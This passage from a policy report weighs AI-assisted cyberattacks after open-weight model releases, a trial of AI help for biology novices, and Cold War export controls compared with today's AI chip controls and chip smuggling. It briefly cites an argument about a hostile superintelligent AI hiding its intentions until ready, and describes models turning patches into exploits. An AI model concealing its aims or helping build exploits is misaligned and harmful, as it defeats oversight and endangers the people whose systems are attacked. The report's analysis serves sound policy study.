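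The best-known episode in the troubles of that autumn involved defenders using closed models. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws during audits with models from OpenAI and Google. The episode therefore doesn't support attributing that autumn's troubles to open-weight models, as people often do, partly because GLM-5.3's weights had come out at the end of August.

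Word of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks. Much of the early disruption therefore came from the sites' own precautions.

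Someone could have used an open-weight model to turn the PHP repairs into an exploit, as Epoch AI did with Firefox's, but only evidence from an actual attack could show that anyone did. To blame open weights for a breach, an investigator has to establish which model the attacker ran and whether a rented model or an ordinary hacking tool would have worked as well. Identifying the model is becoming harder. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new malicious software for every victim, so investigators can no longer recognise a group by its usual tools.

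### Would an open-weight Mythos have been survivable?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it feared what criminals would do with such a model. In early October, Lambert argued that this fear had been exaggerated and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had been released by accident in April. By October, in Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

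Lambert added that people who warned of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a prediction that events could prove wrong. Their warnings varied in strength. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminal hands. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. A bad year for security teams might fit Anthropic's wording but fall far short of Wiblin's.

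Lambert's comparison overlooks the head start that defenders had. GLM-5.3's weights became available more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then defenders had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, as Fasano and colleagues report. If criminals had had the same model in April, they could have found those flaws first. A quiet September is therefore weaker evidence about an April release than Lambert assumed, and one month was too short for most attacks to come to light anyway.

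Two more incidents followed later in October: PHP2Shell, a critical flaw in the software-development platform GitLab, and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People began to call the month "Black October". In a new post on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" was the wrong word for anyone who had not expected turbulence, because the software industry would have to spend heavily to change how it works. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had given measured warnings of instability, but saw the Firefox result as a reason for some calm, since a hacker with an exploit still has to carry out the other stages of an attack.

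This was less of a reversal than it may seem. Lambert had already granted in an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that cyberattacks were a more tangible danger than those people feared from open models in the GPT-4 era.

Other writers disagree about how to judge the danger. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* emphasises the volume of attempts. A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, is cheap enough for someone with modest savings to run day and night, will help with almost any task, and needs very little human involvement. On this view, the danger comes from millions of mediocre attempts that cost almost nothing, and comparing the best models does not reveal it. The Argentine case fits this view, although it was one attack on one weak target.

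Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is closer to Lambert's view. It accepts that criminals with open-weight models may do billions of dollars of damage, but argues that society can see the damage from hacking build up and react. Other dangers, such as a hostile superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready, have to be stopped in advance because they may give no warning. This argument is persuasive about the survival of society as a whole, but it offers less reassurance to a small hospital, which may not get a second chance to react.

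Lambert's post was published before the November reports. The reports support the forecast of an acceleration, since the NCSC describes attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. They also weaken the claim that little had changed. Lambert and the moderate critics now seem to agree on most of what has happened, but to disagree about how bad it is for breaches to rise by 30% to 100% in a year.

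### What defenders have gained

Firefox was also where defenders got one of their clearest benefits from AI. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better scaffolding, which produced more useful findings and fewer false ones.

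Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this will eventually favour defenders. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If a model can find every flaw that a skilled person can, both sides can find flaws easily, and defenders can repair the ones they find. An elite researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview had turned up, which Mozilla took as a sign that there are no entirely new kinds left to discover. Since the number of flaws in a program is finite, defenders could in principle find them all.

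Epoch AI's attacks came five months after that effort and worked on every version of Firefox it tried. The number of flaws can be finite and still large, and programmers keep adding code that may contain new ones. Repairs also give attackers clues about the flaws, which they can use until users get the update. Mozilla may be right about the long run, but it will have to get repairs to users faster. Both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues suggest keeping repairs secret until they are ready to ship.

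Most software is harder to update than a browser. Even with Microsoft's automatic service for large organisations, a Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of computers, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues worry more about medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for every change. Finding a flaw doesn't help the people who run such equipment until they have a fix and permission to install it.

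Defenders also have more to lose when an agent makes a mistake. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, because automated defences were too immature to rely on. An attacker can move on to another victim if an agent crashes a server, but the same mistake by a hospital's defensive agent would cause the outage the hospital was trying to prevent.

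### The biology trial

The best evidence for biology comes from an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or only the internet. In the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled parts of the work of producing a virus.

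AI made no significant difference to the main result. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, but even that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered novices.

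The trial makes it unlikely that the models of the time turned novices into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a moderate benefit, because only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The result fits OpenAI's tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which did better on written questions than on laboratory procedures.

The age of the models limits the result more than the size of the trial does. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the best open-weight models of December 2026 are well ahead of the closed models the participants used. It is unknown whether they are also better at coaching a beginner through practical work, because success depends partly on dexterity and on noticing what has gone wrong. People have also had more practice using AI since the trial. Repeating the trial with current models would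 be much more informative than another written test.

The trial provides little evidence about other kinds of attacker. A trained biologist might gain more than a novice from help with one unfamiliar step, or might need no help at all. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

### What is still scarce

In hacking, AI has largely removed the need for expertise to turn published patches into exploits, at least for some widely used software. Work that took a specialist weeks now costs one or two thousand dollars once someone has set up the system. Anthropic found in its records of misuse that attackers no longer needed great technical sophistication to work across every stage of an attack. It expects the scaffold around the model, rather than the prompts people type, to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future.

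An attacker still needs a target with a weakness that nobody has fixed. There are many such targets, but defenders can reduce their number by fixing weaknesses, and a well-protected target remains hard to break into. Epoch AI's failure against Chrome is the best example, although a better model could succeed within months. Attackers who want to stay inside a network also have to avoid notice, which the agents of 2026 do badly.

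Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, were also overloaded during the October wave, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Breaking in had apparently become easier than dealing with the victims afterwards. This shortage of time probably limited the damage for a while, but negotiation is mostly written conversation, so agents may soon take over much of it. State-backed groups that want to spy or destroy would not face this limit because they have no ransom to negotiate.

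In biology, practical skill was still a serious obstacle in the summer of 2025, since more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks with or without AI. An attacker also needs equipment, suitable materials and enough time to fail repeatedly. Models can explain what to buy but can't supply it, and a download doesn't help an attacker get any of these things the way it helps them get an exploit. A hacker can try thousands of targets in a day at little cost, but a person working with living material has to wait for it to grow in each attempt.

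## What export controls on computers and encryption achieved

Governments can withhold a part that stays scarce. Western governments withheld computers from the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and the United States also restricted exports of supercomputers and encryption software. Unlike the present controls on AI chips, these policies have ended, so we can ask what each one denied, for how long, and what harm it caused.

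### CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in Paris in January 1950 and lasted until 1994. It began with seven members and grew to include Japan and most of NATO. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom's three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. Computers and related technology were among the most frequent entries.

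CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each member enforced the lists itself and needed the consent of all the others to sell an embargoed item. Exceptions became common, and their yearly value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half of the requests came from the United States, which wanted the strictest rules but was also the preferred or only supplier of many computers.

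Strict export controls threatened America's allies more than America. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, cites figures that put trade with the East at 1.7% of American exports but 2–6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. Much of this trade was in goods that nobody wanted to embargo, so the figures indicate how exposed each side was but don't measure actual losses.

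### Copies of the IBM 360 and the PDP-11

The Soviet Union could build computers without Western help, and in 1951 it completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe. But it built few computers, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of one important model and its successor in about 15 years, while IBM made over 14,000 of a comparable series between 1960 and 1963.

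In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's modular System/360, whose parts American rivals were also imitating. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), they did so chiefly to avoid the risks of an untried design, though the large supply of IBM software and design information was also an important reason. A computer that used the same instructions as a 360 could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing. Goodman argues that nobody could have kept these programs from the Soviet bloc, because thousands of IBM customers had them and several Eastern European countries had legally bought smaller 360s. The CIA concludes that IBM's technical documents, both public and confidential, helped the designers more than captured machines did.

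Ryad computers reproduced the functions of the IBM 360 with different components, but some models were more compatible with it than others. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German model, while Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on a Soviet one. The first Ryad models went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's. Goodman estimated that copying the 360 took as long as IBM had needed to develop it.

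The same countries then jointly developed the SM series of smaller computers from designs by two American companies, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment. Some SM models could run programs written for Digital Equipment's PDP-11, one of the most popular minicomputers of the 1970s.

Choosing a proven design also meant starting late, since engineers could copy a computer only after someone else had built it. The CIA put the Soviet lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow. The agency predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

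### Smuggling and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer codenamed Farewell gave the West detailed records of Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review by an expert panel, summarises them. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests from Soviet industry for specific equipment or documents. About 70% of the items they obtained were subject to export controls. The collectors may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors, but the operation was clearly very large.

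Smugglers relied on front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 of them at one point. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven Digital Equipment VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, and tried to send them to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

The most notorious breach involved machine tools. Americans spying for the Soviet Union had told it that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, Wrubel writes. In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation arranged to buy four milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine, and the computers to control them from Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company. The machines could cut along nine axes, which made it possible to shape quieter propellers. The companies told licensing officials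 that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install them, and Western intelligence apparently did not notice until 1985.

A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* puts the price of the equipment at only $17 million, but calls the damage estimate hyperbolic because it rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Soviet Union had also acquired more than these four machines. According to a Norwegian police report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, a Kongsberg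 subsidiary sold the Soviets 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984.

Enforcement came late. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the machines were sold, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed.

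Production equipment, such as a precision grinder or milling machine, is worth more to a smuggler than finished goods because it can make large numbers of other parts. The National Academies panel thought that a few diverted computers or chips would rarely matter, because copying them requires factories and skills that can't be learned from the product itself.

### The Soviet lag and its causes

American analysts repeatedly tried to measure how far behind the Soviet Union was. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) gives a range for the lag in computer hardware overall, and the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains an estimate for military technology.

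| Source | What it compares | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, estimate of 1983 | Technology available for future military systems | About 5 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Several kinds of computer technology | 3 years for internal memory, over 10 for the best magnetic storage |
| CIA, November 1985 | Computer hardware | 4–10 years |
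| CIA report of 1986, cited by Merton | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 years |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most technology with both civilian and military uses | 5–10 years |

Comparing dates of first delivery understates how far the Soviet Union lagged, because it ignores quantity and quality. The CIA thought that including these would add at least several years to the gap. It suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-Communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983.

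Some historians credit CoCom with this result. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also describe poor enforcement and mixed results. The Soviet Union never caught up, but it might not have caught up without an embargo either.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was significant. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and the Soviet Union did not close the gap in between. This is a weak test of the controls, because the relaxed rules still blocked many of the best computers. In a 1986 report, the CIA judged that controls were "possibly" a factor in the Soviet lag in semiconductors but put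 more blame on Soviet production and management.

The evidence for what went wrong inside the Soviet Union is much better. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it made, so its managers had little reason to care about disk drives, printers or repairs. Goodman reports that repairs taking hours or days in the United States could take a year there. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the expected 15. The room had no air conditioning, and the machine kept overheating.

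Even legal access to a whole factory did not solve these problems. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a rugged kind of computer memory, and handed it over in December 1976. The company stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

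Imported computers often went to the wrong place. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, several military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Soviet buyers often outbid one another, which made scarce equipment even scarcer. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, argues that the important question about imported technology is whether the buyer can absorb it, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it, which the Soviet Union usually couldn't do.

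The embargo may have made this weakness worse. A company that smuggles in a computer can't easily ask the manufacturer for training, spare parts or a visiting engineer. But the Soviet government also restricted its own specialists' travel, and Goodman considers personal contact a very effective way to pass on technology. Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence for the controls is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders expected to gain if the controls were removed, but not how much they would have gained. The controls probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, but nobody knows by how many years.

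### Supercomputers and the MTOPS threshold

After CoCom ended, the United States continued to require licences for exporting powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China. It needed a number to separate them from ordinary ones, and used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The official formula rated each processor by how many calculations it could perform in a second, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled. For n processors that shared the same memory, it then gave the whole computer a rating of

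CTP = TP1 + 0.75 × (TP2 + … + TPn)

where TP is the rating of one processor and CTP stands for composite theoretical performance. A computer with 32 processors of 7,800 MTOPS each would score 7,800 + 0.75 × 31 × 7,800, or about 189,000. The score is theoretical because it assumes that every processor is always busy. A real program often has to wait for data.

The limit rose quickly:

| Date | Level above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence |
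|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose from 1,500 to 190,000 in the six years from January 1996, which is about 127-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. The total increase since 1993 was nearly a thousandfold.

### The Stanford study of what is controllable

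The 1996 change relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, who had earlier written about Ryad, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a government can control a computer only if it and the industry are willing to pay what it costs to track the machines. They named six things that affect the difficulty:

- the computer's power
- how easily its owner can upgrade it
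- its physical size
- how many units the manufacturer sells
- whether it sells them directly or through resellers
- the price of the cheapest version

A small computer that thousands of people buy from dealers is much harder to track than a room-sized machine that a manufacturer sells to 50 known customers. The study estimated that American computers became uncontrollable after about two years on the market, because owners had started to replace them and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

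The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence for these conclusions. The study assumed that some computers would leak to countries of concern and said that preventing this cost too much, but never calculated the cost. Its cut-offs were also vague. The number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The researchers had also been asked to assess how well countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes, but did not because the government had not collected the necessary data.

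GAO, however, found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS unrestricted from suppliers outside the United States, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls. American agencies also had no evidence that anyone had secretly upgraded an exported computer beyond the limit.

The relaxed rules let some computers reach prohibited buyers. Most sales no longer needed an export licence, so the number of licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

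How much such computers help a weapons programme depends on what else it has. A US Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, found that personal computers were adequate for designing a simple nuclear weapon. More powerful computers would help China most, especially if a ban on nuclear tests took effect. Countries also needed good data from earlier tests, and India and Pakistan could make better use of computers after their explosions in May 1998.

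### Clusters of ordinary computers

By 2000, buyers could get around the limit without smuggling anything, by linking ordinary computers over a network into a cluster that worked on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. A computing centre in India advertised its own cluster design while on an American list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. GAO had criticised the Stanford study for weak evidence two years earlier, but now concluded that the controls were ineffective. The Stanford researchers had already warned that clustering would undermine the controls.

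A cluster was easier to build than to operate. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that the expertise to build one was available worldwide, including in China and India. Running one meant scheduling hundreds of separate problems and moving data between computers, disks and archives. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software for this, but owners of home-made clusters had to do it by hand.

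Clusters also suit some problems better than others. If 95% of a calculation can be divided among 100 computers but the other 5% has to run on one of them, the cluster takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 of the time a single computer would, so it is only about 17 times as fast. Sending data across the network reduces the gain further. A search through millions of independent possibilities loses little of the potential speedup, but a simulation whose parts constantly affect one another can lose a great deal.

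This may explain why parts of the American government disagreed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the State Department considered powerful computers impossible to control because countries could build clusters instead. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. GAO sided with those who were sceptical of relaxing the controls, noting that the new limit of 190,000 would let countries of concern buy computers they had found difficult to build.

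The government justified that limit by predicting that ten companies would soon sell 32-processor computers that approached it. By May 2002, only one was making them. The prediction had come from the industry, and officials had not formally studied it. Commerce Department data suggested that few customers in the restricted countries wanted such machines, so keeping the old limit for another year or two would probably have cost American companies little.

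### Encryption and the limits on key length

Encryption software was even harder to control because anyone could copy it. The software scrambles a message with a secret key, and someone without the key can try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion guesses a second, finding a 40-bit key takes about nine minutes on average, a 56-bit key more than a year, and a 128-bit key far longer than the age of the universe.

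In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days, mostly using idle office computers.

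At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. That limit also soon became outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

Strong encryption had been available abroad all along. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Later versions of PGP used a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland, so part of the technology the United States was trying to keep at home was not American. The export rules also exempted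 printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and turned it back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department said he needed an arms-export licence. He challenged the rules in court, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US constitution. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but did not set a binding precedent in the appeals court.

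The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after one technical review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government. Restrictions remained for a few countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

The key-length limits did affect what most people used. Anyone who cared enough to install PGP had strong encryption from the early 1990s, but foreigners who relied on their browser's built-in encryption had weak encryption until about 2000. The weak encryption probably helped American intelligence agencies read ordinary traffic, though only they know how much, and it also exposed that traffic to criminals. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. By then anyone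 could break such a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

### What held across all three cases

The controls did least to stop small groups of experts doing high-priority work. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important low-volume projects, and that shortages affected everyone else. Weapons laboratories could hire people to run a difficult cluster, and anyone determined to hide a message could find PGP. The controls deprived people who needed large numbers of machines, or a finished product that worked without expert help. Such controls may be useful to a government that fears an adversary's whole economy or army, but they are much less useful against a threat that needs only a few copies.

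Export limits also became outdated as ordinary computers improved. Regulators could leave a limit alone until cheap equipment made it meaningless, as happened with the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, or keep raising it and release computers it had once covered. Either way, the controls only delayed the spread of the technology. The delay was longest for technology such as chips, for which the Soviet Union needed its own factories and experienced workers, and shortest where it needed only documents or software.

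Encryption is the closest of these precedents to open-weight models, because both are easy to copy. But a good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computation. Before anyone publishes a model's weights, a government therefore has a better chance of stopping their spread than it had with encryption. After publication, stopping the spread is about as hard as it was with encryption, except that large models still need expensive hardware to run.

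Governments collected little evidence about whether the controls worked. GAO found that officials relaxed the computer controls in 1996 without assessing the threat from the countries concerned. Officials sent inspectors to check some exported computers, but China did not allow the inspections. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where the buyer said it was, but not what it was calculating.

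## What controls on AI chips have achieved since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the controls were meant to make it harder for China to obtain advanced chips, manufacture its own, and build and maintain supercomputers.

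These controls had a better chance than the sanctions on drone parts, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips.

### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

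Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Chinese companies can still link many weaker chips together, as buyers did with ordinary computers in the 1990s, but then they pay more for electricity and networking.

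The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it. Restricting this memory limits how many AI chips a Chinese company can finish, even if it has plenty of processors.

Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, so Chinese factories have to use an older generation.

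Many of these products are not American, but the United States claims authority over them through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A December 2024 rule extended this authority to more foreign-made goods and added the controls on high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

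### How the rules changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Stricter chip limits, which also cover Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and new checks for chip factories |
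| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries |

The original limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November and ended these sales.

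The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits. The Trump administration dropped it after protests from companies and allies, but took 18 months to repeal it formally. The rule had moved the ban on unlicensed sales to Chinese companies abroad into another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the ban still applied (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the administration announced it was dropping the rule, the bureau confirmed that the ban did still apply.

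By then the government had also loosened the rules on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. The exporter has to show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

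A congressional committee later published the number of approvals. Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,000 (AsiaOne, 2026, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). If the 50% cap applied to all of these, the makers would have needed to sell about 1.76 million chips in the US to ship them all. In July a Commerce Department official said only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them.

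### Smuggling

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low estimate would be correct only if almost no smuggling went undetected.

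*No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure is more recent and newer chips do more computation per watt. SemiAnalysis sells much of its data to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

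Trade statistics provide some public evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, where the server imports China recorded were 75 times the exports Taiwan recorded. China records imports by where they were made and Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures.

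That mismatch shows that servers took an indirect route, which may be legal. The category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict. The price is better evidence of what was shipped. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical only of AI servers. They estimate that at least $11 billion of this trade took place in 2026, and they believe that the United States is the largest source of diverted chips.

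Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Megaspeed and the problem of shell companies

A Chinese company can also get chips through a foreign company that it secretly controls. The hearing was largely about whether this had happened at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

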